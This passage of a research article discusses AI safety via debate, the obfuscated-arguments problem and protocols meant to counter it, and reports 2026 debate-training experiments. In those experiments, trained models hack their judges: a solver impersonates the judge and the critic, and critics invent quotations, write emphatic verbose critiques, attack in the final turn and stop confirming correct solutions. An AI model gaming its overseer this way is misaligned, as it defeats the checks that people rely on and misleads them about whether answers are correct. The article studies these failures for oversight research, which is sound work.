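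Barnes and Christiano included this difficulty in their definition of the problem. They gave three reasons why an honest debater might fail to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw. The claim may be false, the debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it from an intuition that a debate can't convey.

Their rules already revealed some of what a critic knows, because a debater had to give up part of its score to choose the next branch. A critic who knows where the flaw is will give up the points, because winning the debate more than makes up for them. But a critic may refuse either because the argument is sound or because the flaw is too hard to find, so the judge learns little from a refusal.

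### Why primality testing and factoring differ

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater relies on a proof that a primality test works, while the dishonest one asserts that there are no factors below or above a number X. A failed search for a mistake is strong evidence for the proof but almost no evidence for the assertion. One reason is that the proof is fairly short. Another, which Barnes gave in 2025 in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, is that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct.

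For example, one simple test relies on Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and a is a smaller positive whole number, then aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Any other remainder therefore proves that N is composite. A dishonest debater might claim the reverse, that a remainder of 1 proves N is prime. Someone who knows number theory would recognise this as a common mistake and could refute it with a small case. When a is 2 and N is 341, the remainder is 1, but 341 is 11 × 31.

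The debaters can't tell from what they know about primes whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X. They could only search, and a computer that tried a trillion possible factors a second for a century would test about 3 × 10²¹ of more than 10³⁰⁷ candidates. Faster methods exist, but none is fast enough.

Concepts like these would help even if the proof were very long. Suppose the debaters expand it into about a million steps through 20 rounds of splitting every part in two. A critic who can tell which half contains a mistake 99% of the time will reach the mistake in 82% of debates. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a flaw and that critic finds nothing, the chance falls to just over 4%. A critic who has to guess at every split would reach the mistake about once in a million debates. The tree of steps is the same size in both cases, so the judge can't tell which kind of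 critic is debating by looking at it.

Confidence in such concepts can also be misplaced. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. They had the right concepts to check the proof, but anyone who took their failure to find a mistake as near-certain evidence that it was correct would have been wrong.

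Barnes hoped for a protocol that would let the judge tell whether a debate follows the structure of the debaters' understanding, so that the debaters could easily identify which branch contained a flaw if there were one. This is hard to test because there may be no flaw to find, so the judge can only look for indirect signs.

### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument should start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes similarly told Filan that, to deal with persuasive tricks in general, debaters could argue about whether a claim uses a dubious strategy. Barnes also suggested that separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious and that the rules could prohibit certain styles of argument.

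The 2020 rules already had a place for such a dispute. Each round included a "meta-debate" question about which answer was better given the subclaims made in that round. This was meant to stop debaters from combining true subclaims in a misleading way. A similar question could be whether the critic would have found a flaw in those subclaims.

For a judge to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, the obfuscated ones need a distinguishing feature that a debater can point out. The RSA argument has one, because it only asserts the absence of something that is hard to find. For the physics arguments, Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates. The first is that an obfuscated argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. Honest arguments often do too, because a debater may have reached the answer through shortcuts and has to justify them to the judge or construct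 an argument without them. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, but so were some of the honest ones.

The new debate can also become obfuscated. Suppose the honest debater says that nobody in quantum physics would split a problem this way. The dishonest debater can reply that the approach is standard and support this with many subclaims about the type of problem and the usual methods. The honest debater may know that the reply is wrong but be unable to find the false subclaim. A dishonest critic can also call a sound argument suspicious, and the honest prover then has to defend the argument's style as well as its content.

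### Why "this feels messy" is hard to convey

An obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge. The opposing expert may find it suspicious at once but struggle to explain why. The reply to the reader gave the example of someone who has done many physics problems and feels that one approach will make things messy while another "feels cleaner".

This feeling may be very good evidence. Experts who expect an approach to get messy may be noticing that it leads to subclaims nobody can settle, which is what the judge needs to know. But, as with the preference for energy arguments over forces, the expert no longer remembers the problems that produced the feeling, and the opponent can claim to feel the opposite. The judge can't check the feeling by trying both approaches either, because a beginner finds both messy.

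Developers could instead measure how reliable such feelings are on problems with known answers. Suppose a debater calls 90% of obfuscated arguments messy but only 10% of honest ones. If the judge initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an argument is obfuscated, the complaint raises it to about 69%. But this works only if debaters complain as selectively when they are trying to win. A critic who calls every opposing argument messy gives the judge no information. Developers can penalise false complaints on problems where they know the answer, but the debaters must then stay selective on problems where nobody knows it. Barnes and Christiano hoped that imitative generalisation, which puts what a model has learned from data into a form people can consult, would solve this problem.

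### Challenging the prover with a planted solution

A more formal approach is to test whether the prover can really answer the kind of question its argument depends on. Brown-Cohen and Irving explored this in 2024, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and claims to know that each interval contains none. Bob can't find the factors, but he can challenge her as follows:

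1. He picks two new large primes and multiplies them.
2. He gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the original debate, and asks whether a particular interval contains a factor.
3. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may continue the debate on the new number.
4. If the copy answers "I don't know", Bob has to go back and challenge a step in the original argument.

If the copy says that an interval contains no factor when Bob knows it does, he can win by revealing the factor, which the judge can check with one division. Bob chose the factors before multiplying them, so the problem is easy for him but as hard as the original for anyone who sees only the product.

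The method works only if Bob can create problems with planted solutions and Alice can't distinguish them from the problems that come up in real debates. If Bob's primes are unusual, the copy may recognise the tests and say "I don't know" only on them.

Some problems don't allow planting. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length string, and nobody can feasibly reverse the process. Suppose the problem gives a random string x and asks for a second string w such that the hash of both together is all zeros. To plant a solution, Bob would have to find a pair that gives all zeros, which is infeasible for him too. If Bob can choose a different target, y, planting is easy. He picks x and w at random, calculates their hash and uses it as y. Alice can't feasibly tell this y from a random one.

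Brown-Cohen and Irving considered assuming that each problem is about as likely to arise as its opposite. Bob could then write down a problem and a possible solution. If the solution works, he poses the problem, and if it doesn't, he poses the opposite problem, which it does solve. For example, he might draw a route on a road map. If the route is at most 100 kilometres long, he asks whether there is a route that short, and otherwise he asks whether there is a longer one that never visits the same junction twice. A computer can easily find a short route, but finding a long one is infeasible in general on large maps. An honest Alice who understands short routes perfectly could therefore fail when asked for a long one, so the assumption requires too much of her.

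Bob also can't plant a known answer in every ordinary subject. In mechanics, he could pick hidden weights, simulate how they move and ask the copy to work out the weights from the motion. But he can't invent a legal dispute and know how a court would decide it, so he has no such answer to use against Alice.

### When the copy answers "I don't know"

A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the copy can always answer "I don't know". It can tell that it doesn't know the factors of the new number, even if it doesn't know that Bob is testing it. Bob then has to go back to the original argument, where he can only guess.

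If Alice answers "I don't know", that doesn't prove she was bluffing, because she might know the factors of the first number for a special reason, such as having multiplied them herself. According to the reply to the commenter, Bob would need a "coupling argument", which shows that the new problems are about as hard for Alice as the original. Repeated failures would then be evidence against her claim. If she could solve 3% of such problems, she would fail 100 in a row only about 5% of the time, so 100 failures would make her claim to have settled 1,000 intervals hard to believe.

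The reply conceded that nobody knew how to state such a similarity assumption in a useful form, or how to make this protocol work without one. It promised a different protocol with better properties. A year later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, which removes the need to know whether Bob would have found a flaw. Its drawback is that an honest Alice earns little for a fragile argument, even if Bob could easily have found any flaw in it.

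### Giving one side more resources

Brown-Cohen proposes another way to test the critic's search, by checking whether the verdict depends on which debater has more resources. Developers would run the debate twice, once with ten times as much thinking time for Alice and once with ten times as much for Bob. If the verdict changed, the judge would treat the question as unsettled.

A failed search for a flaw can be good evidence for a claim such as having found the shortest delivery route. Suppose Alice makes that claim, and there is a 20% chance that she is wrong. If a shorter route exists, Bob has a 50% chance of finding one in an hour and a 95% chance in ten hours. If he finds none, the chance that Alice is wrong falls to 11% after one hour and 1.2% after ten.

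Bob fails to find the factors of RSA-2048 with either amount of time, so the verdict stays the same even though Alice is wrong. A stable verdict is therefore good evidence only if extra time would have made a flaw much easier to find. To know that, the judge has to understand how hard the search is, which was the original difficulty. Alice can also make the test less useful by splitting her argument further. Ten times the resources let Bob search ten times as many leaves, but four more rounds of splitting give him 16 times as many to search.

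The resource test and the planted problems can each cover some cases where the other fails. Planting works on factoring, where extra time doesn't help, and extra time can help in subjects where Bob can't create a problem with a known answer. But neither works on the hash problem with a target of all zeros, because Bob can't plant a solution and searching longer gets him no noticeably closer to one. This problem is artificial, and nobody has shown how often ordinary subjects produce anything like it.

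### What a solution would add

A working protocol of the kind Barnes hopes for would let judges trust some arguments that are both very long and fragile when written out for people. One example is the million-step version of the primality proof, which a single false step could ruin. No stability condition covers it for that reason, and it could be made too long for anyone to write out. But if the judge knew that the critic could find the right branch 99.9% of the time at each of the 20 splits, a failed search would lower the judge's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 0.5%.

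This would solve the problem only for honest debaters who know that the opponent would have found a flaw but can't convince the judge of this. If the opponent wouldn't have found one, the judge should withhold trust under the protocol, even when the argument is correct. Debate therefore still couldn't establish some true conclusions, including any that the debaters can defend only with arguments they don't understand well enough to check.

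The protocol would also not elicit all of a model's latent knowledge, the goal of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). When a model knows something but has no argument for it that a person could follow, as in the Klingon example, the critic has no argument to search for flaws, so a better way to judge its search doesn't help.

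## What language models trained by debate have done

Most of the evidence about what debaters learn in training dates from 2026. In earlier experiments, the debaters were usually people or models that hadn't been trained to debate, and they often argued about a passage the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was an exception, and reported that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters were trained to win.

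In most of the newer experiments, a model writes a solution to a problem, a critic comments on it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. Researchers choose problems with known answers so they can measure how often the solutions and the judge's decisions are right. A debater may learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Judge hacking and obfuscation can both let a false answer win, but they need different remedies. A better judge would be harder to hack, but an obfuscated argument can defeat even a judge who correctly assesses every claim it examines, because nobody can point out the false one.

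### Debate training on competition mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and can solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below 67% and soon passed it.

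The same network plays Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. Both can reason privately first. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so if she wins six of the eight votes, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the judge but without Bob. They also trained her with a program that checked her answers against the correct ones, which gives a rough upper limit on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve.

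| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate achieved 45% of the possible gain, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also differed in their prompts and word limits, and the ceiling came from a single run.

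After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell without Bob even as her reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with him. This difference matters more because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Without Bob, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop the same habits, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

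The ability to fool the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice did much worse on new problems than on the training ones if she was rewarded for correct answers, but the gap was far smaller if her reward came from the judge. They suggest that a debater may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This would favour crude tricks over obfuscation early in training, because an obfuscated argument needs new subclaims for each problem.

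### What Bob learned

Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely later, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. A second version told him to argue against Alice, and he ended up behaving the same way.

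When the researchers put no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that even with these limits, Bob used bold type and capitals to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. But Bob may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in 150 words.

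The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and a single critique. A reply made no difference with the normal judge. Alice's replies also fell short of ideal honest argument, since they used capitals and accused Bob of bad faith.

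In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. So it was easier to win by solving these problems correctly than by defending a mistake. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a deceptive habit from earlier training.

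Breaking solutions into small pieces didn't protect the judge. When the researchers had Alice write short numbered steps and left Bob out, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with ordinary solutions. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. But Alice wrote all the steps at once and nobody challenged any of them, so the experiment didn't test decomposition in debate.

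### A critic that defeats correct solutions

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a similar experiment that another team published in July 2026. That team's debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition math problems. In the short version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution and the critic responded. In the long version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic had the last word.

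The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate finished between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, which was nearly perfect at the start, the methods were not clearly different.

The Llama judge's verdicts got worse while the solutions got better. After the first 50 steps of training on the long version, its verdicts were correct much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In the long version, it also learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

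The proposer could still learn from such a judge because training compared eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose four of them are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so a correct solution earns 0.04 more than average and a wrong one 0.04 less. Training therefore still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, even though the judge rejects nearly everything. If the critic became equally persuasive against correct and wrong solutions, this difference would vanish.

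The plotted comparison comes from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the judge-only baseline. The DeepMind researchers add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

In both experiments, the critic learned to make an honest proposer lose. A judge who rejected every argument that might be obfuscated would also make honest proposers lose. But the proposer's solutions in these experiments were short, so a more careful judge could have checked them and ignored the critic's tone.

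### Whether training the critic helps

Full training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on oversight, used a cheaper substitute called best-of-N selection. Its researchers generated many responses and selected the ones that did best with the judge, without changing the model's weights. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model and cost around $500.

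They could then vary the pressure on each side separately. For example, picking the best of ten random draws from a pool of 50 solutions raises the chance of choosing the judge's favourite from 2% to about 18%. The critic's responses are selected the same way, but ranked by how much they reduce the proposer's chance of winning.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, formal proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. On the programming questions, when the judge alone selected solutions, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

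Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. Its researchers compared debate with a proposer that had no critic but was given a similar amount of extra thinking. Debate did better in programming and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques and replies made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A critic that was prompted but not optimised provided nearly all the benefit. The researchers leave open whether optimising the critic can help, because their estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger and the critic left little room for improvement on some questions. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic would often raise several false objections before finding a real flaw, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it.

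In preliminary runs of the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers concluded that Alice and Bob have to train together. The results may differ because a model in training can adapt over many steps to what a fixed critic misses, while best-of-N selection can only choose among responses the model already gives.

That difference also limits what researchers can learn about obfuscation from selection. If a model produces a workable obfuscated argument once in a thousand attempts, a pool of 50 solutions has only about a 5% chance of containing one. Training could make such arguments more common by first rewarding simpler versions of them.

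### What judges do with a critique

Debate can also fail because the judge doesn't make good use of the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* without training any debaters. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on mathematics, code and ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

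The judges' score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 61% of the time but scores 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With the author's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
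| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

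Most of the benefit of debate comes from the critic's opening statement, and further replies add almost nothing. The measured benefit also depends on the baseline. For the gpt-oss pair in mathematics, debate beats a one-sided defence, but only because the defence misleads the judge. The judge does just as well with the solution alone as with a debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their paper on the puzzles and code, Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges must be above a certain level of capability to benefit. They give two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judges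 that benefited from debate kept checking. The paper covers only five pairings, so these conditions are plausible but not established.

Even the better judges seem to rely heavily on the critic's opinion. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap arises because harder questions mislead both models. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without checking it much of the time, although they had told it to verify the solution for itself.

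A commenter objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate" and was closer to a grader with some help. The objection matters for obfuscation because the critic's incentives affect whether the judge can trust it. A critic with nothing to gain can tell the judge that an answer is wrong even if it can't find the mistake, and the judge may be right to believe it. Once training rewards the critic for every rejection, as it did for Bob, the critic gives the same warning about correct solutions, so the judge can no longer rely on it.

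### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tried to train models in the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed against obfuscation. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a given answer was correct. Most runs used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and others used models with 3 billion and 8 billion. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final subclaims.

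Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. The prover's average reward was negative or close to zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The prover was behaving much as it had before training, since a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat.

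In their abstract, Guan and Hou say that the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, and they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their results support this only weakly, because the prover hardly changed during training and so didn't learn to exploit the estimator. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it at most 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations, or 24 updates.

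The estimator's failure is more informative because Guan and Hou gave it an easier task than the protocol does. They trained it directly on labels from the more capable models, penalising the squared difference between its predicted probability and the label. In real use, nobody would have reliable labels for the hard subclaims. An estimator that can't learn from labels is unlikely to learn from the game alone, although a larger model might learn from either.

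The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the protocol resists obfuscation. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept the debates shallow, which excluded the deep trees and long chains of subclaims where obfuscation arises. They also had no measure of obfuscation and no set of arguments with hidden flaws.

### Whether these experiments could have revealed obfuscation

The tactics these teams describe are impersonation, verbosity, invented quotations, emphatic language, quibbles and last-minute attacks. None of them is an obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense, because a competent reader could identify the flaw in each. Models evidently learn cruder ways to win when these are available. This supports the prediction that obfuscation would not be the first dishonest strategy to appear, but not the stronger claim that it would never appear.

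The closest thing to a sign of obfuscation comes from an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that trained Bob on the correct answers while keeping Alice's model fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Bob could therefore often tell that a solution was wrong without being able to convince the judge.

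The researchers suggest that the judge may have been noisy or slow to change its mind, but an obfuscated argument would produce the same pattern. They could distinguish these explanations by checking whether Bob's critiques identified the actual mistake. If they did, the judge was at fault for ignoring them. If Bob could tell that the answer was wrong but kept criticizing sound steps, the problem was that he couldn't locate the flaw. Even that result wouldn't show that debaters learn to obfuscate, because Alice wasn't trained to hide anything in this experiment.

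The tasks leave little room for obfuscation. Alice writes her whole solution at once, and Bob reads all of it before he replies. A 40-step solution has only 40 places for a false step, and Bob can consider each one in his private reasoning. The trained model gets about three quarters of the problems right, so Bob can also solve many of them himself and look for where Alice's work differs from his. Alice gets at most one reply, so she has almost no chance to keep splitting a claim into new subclaims.

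In a short solution, the nearest equivalent to an obfuscated argument is a skipped step, where Alice asserts something that Bob can neither prove nor refute. Alice was still skipping steps late in training. Bob could object that the claim was unjustified, and the judge often agreed. This works when a full justification would take a few more lines, because an honest Alice can learn to write them. If the justification would take a million steps, the same objection would defeat an honest Alice too.

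The programming and puzzle tasks have similar limits. A critic can refute a short program by giving one input on which it fails, or a solution to a visual puzzle by pointing to one example it doesn't fit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* states that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to its protocol, so its positive results aren't evidence that the concern is unfounded.

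In the 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving called oversight experiments too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Some experiments from 2026 are much larger, but size alone doesn't answer his complaint. If obfuscation raised the share of wrong answers that win from 10% to 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 debates over wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 28 questions has no realistic chance of detecting it. Even a large enough study couldn't attribute the rise to obfuscation without also ruling out judge hacking.

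### A test that could detect it

A better test would use tasks where obfuscation, if it works at all, has a large effect. It needs arguments too long for the critic to check in full, a way for researchers to find the flaw afterwards, and a judge whose own errors they can rule out. Large computer programs offer all of these. The question might be what a program returns on a certain input. Researchers can run the program to find out, while the debaters can only read it and have time to read only a small part. The test could go as follows:

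1. Tell both debaters the correct answer, but not how the program arrives at it. Each then knows which side is wrong without knowing where the wrong argument fails.
2. Train one debater to defend a wrong answer by breaking it into claims about what each part of the program returns. The critic chooses which claim to pursue.
3. Have a program check the last claim by running that part of the code. This replaces the judge with one that makes no mistakes and ignores tone.
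4. Expand a sample of the arguments in full, and run the code to find every false claim.
5. Give fresh copies of both debaters the expanded arguments and a fixed amount of time, and see how often they can locate a false claim.

If the wrong side wins with an ordinary judge but loses with the error-free one, it was exploiting the judge's errors. It is obfuscating if it still wins with the error-free judge, its arguments contain few false claims, and no copy of either debater can find them. If the critic finds the flaw when given ten times as long, the argument is the weaker kind that Brown-Cohen thought longer debates could handle.

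The effect should be easy to see. Suppose an argument has 1,024 small claims, one of them false, and the critic can examine 32. A critic who checks claims at random will find the false one in about 3 debates out of 100, while a critic who repeatedly splits the argument in two, and understands the code well enough to choose the half with the false claim 95% of the time, will reach it after ten splits in about 60 out of 100. Researchers could also vary the size of the program. Obfuscation should work better as the program grows and stop working when the critic can read all of it.

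The researchers would also need to run debates in which the proposer defends the correct answer under the same limits. Without these debates, a method that blocked every obfuscated argument by rejecting long arguments would seem to pass. If the honest proposer's arguments lose as often as the obfuscated ones, the protocol fails for honest debaters.

Programs suit this test because their parts have definite outputs, but they are closer to mathematics than to law or research planning. For less formal subjects, people would have to act as judges. In the same comments, Barnes argued for using well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and for testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies instead test whether a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow.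 Thirty difficult debates could be enough to test for very high reliability, because judges with an error rate of 10% or more on such debates would get all 30 right at most about 4% of the time.

Guan and Hou recommend waiting until training is stable before using deep trees and hidden flaws to test for obfuscation. Before then, a debater that never obfuscates may not have learned anything. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by writing obfuscated arguments and training a debater to imitate them. If those arguments lose, the strategy doesn't work on that task. If they win but ordinary training never produces them, the debaters haven't found a strategy that works.

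This test can't show whether debaters would choose to obfuscate, because it assigns one of them the wrong answer. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training, letting the proposer pick its own answer and telling neither debater which answer is correct.

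## What research each side recommends

Researchers have had to choose what to work on without knowing how often trained debaters would obfuscate. Some stopped working on debate, some set out to improve its rules or experiments, and others want to use it as it is for as long as it works.

### Leaving debate for other problems

By April 2021, when Filan interviewed her, Barnes was no longer working on debate, and obfuscated arguments seem to have been the main reason. Her team had stopped other dishonest tactics by changing the rules, but decided that obfuscation needed "a completely different approach". The team moved on once it was convinced of this limitation, although Barnes called the evidence "really not very solid".

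Barnes found it easier to move on from debate because she and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train real systems with it. They expected to use something closer to iterated amplification, and studied debate because it was easier to think about and to test with people. When a dishonest strategy won in debate, they took this as a sign of a matching problem in amplification, so the experiments were useful to them even though debate failed. Barnes thought Irving was more inclined to expect people to use debate itself.

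Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, soon after he and Barnes published the obfuscated arguments problem. According to TIME, he left to set up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which went on to work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *AMA*, a public question session that spring, Christiano gave reasons for leaving other than obfuscated arguments, despite the timing. He mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to return to. He would probably have moved earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked to had also left.

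The problem probably had more influence on what Christiano did next. He listed, among the work he was proudest of, a line of theory that led to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and then to his new project. ARC planned to find a training method that laboratories could adopt immediately and that would better prepare them for later systems.

Barnes recommended more interpretability research to Filan, including for people who think that learning everything a model knows is too ambitious. Even a crude sign that a model is thinking about deception could warn its developers before the model acts.

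She also wanted someone to check her team's conclusion by testing whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. But she said a negative result with people might not convince her, because models trained to debate could become much better at obfuscation. The evidence would be stronger if models that had practised extensively still couldn't win with obfuscated arguments, even when the honest side's arguments were long. That result should lead people who left debate because of obfuscation to return. People working on ELK also have reason to return if their methods keep failing to separate honest reporters from dishonest ones when researchers know the answer.

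### Better rules, with proofs

Irving continued to work on debate. He led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before moving to what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as he mentions in *Why I joined AISI*. With Brown-Cohen and others at the two organisations, he developed doubly-efficient debate, then the protocol with planted problems, and then prover-estimator debate, each meant to overcome a limit of the one before. In their plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues call further theory of this kind crucial and name obfuscated arguments as one problem it should address.

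This research resembles cryptography. Because cryptographers can rarely prove outright that nobody can break a code, they prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They also accept a substitute for true randomness if no feasible computation can tell the two apart. Similarly, the proof for prover-estimator debate doesn't require Bob's probabilities to be correct, as long as Alice can't use her abilities to distinguish them from the truth.

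Precise claims also let outsiders find mistakes, as Chen, Li and Xun did with the 2025 theorem. But the assumptions behind debate are much less secure than those behind common encryption methods. People with strong motives have tried for decades to factor large numbers quickly, while researchers have barely begun to test how much of a model's knowledge has stable arguments. A computer also runs an encryption program as written, but a trained debater may never learn the strategy in the theorem.

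These gaps help explain why Barnes, commenting in 2025 on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, was "a bit less excited about pure theory work". She thought research combining theory with experiments could be helpful. Brown-Cohen and Irving said the biggest empirical question was how to design a training setup that works. They suspected their rules were too restrictive to train on exactly as written, and listed the features that experimenters should try to keep. For example, the prover should gain from an inconsistency in the estimator's probabilities only by predicting its direction. A looser game may be easier to train, but the theorem wouldn't cover it, so experimenters would have to show separately that honesty still wins.

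Theorists should change course if most of the questions people need help with turn out to have no stable argument, because the protocol would then refuse to answer most of them. They should also change course if large models keep settling on strategies far from the ones in the proofs when training works properly. Guan and Hou's small models learned too little to show this.

Irving has since widened his own research. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, describes the new organisation, Resolution, as pursuing a portfolio of neglected research bets. Its other founders include Pfau and people from Timaeus, a group that does alignment research using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. The founders' range of backgrounds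 suggests that they don't expect debate theory to be enough on its own.

### What an experiment should have to show

Irving agreed with Barnes that experimenters should test whether trained judges get the right answer almost every time, not just whether they beat a baseline. He said this high standard had set her physics experiments apart from some later ones.

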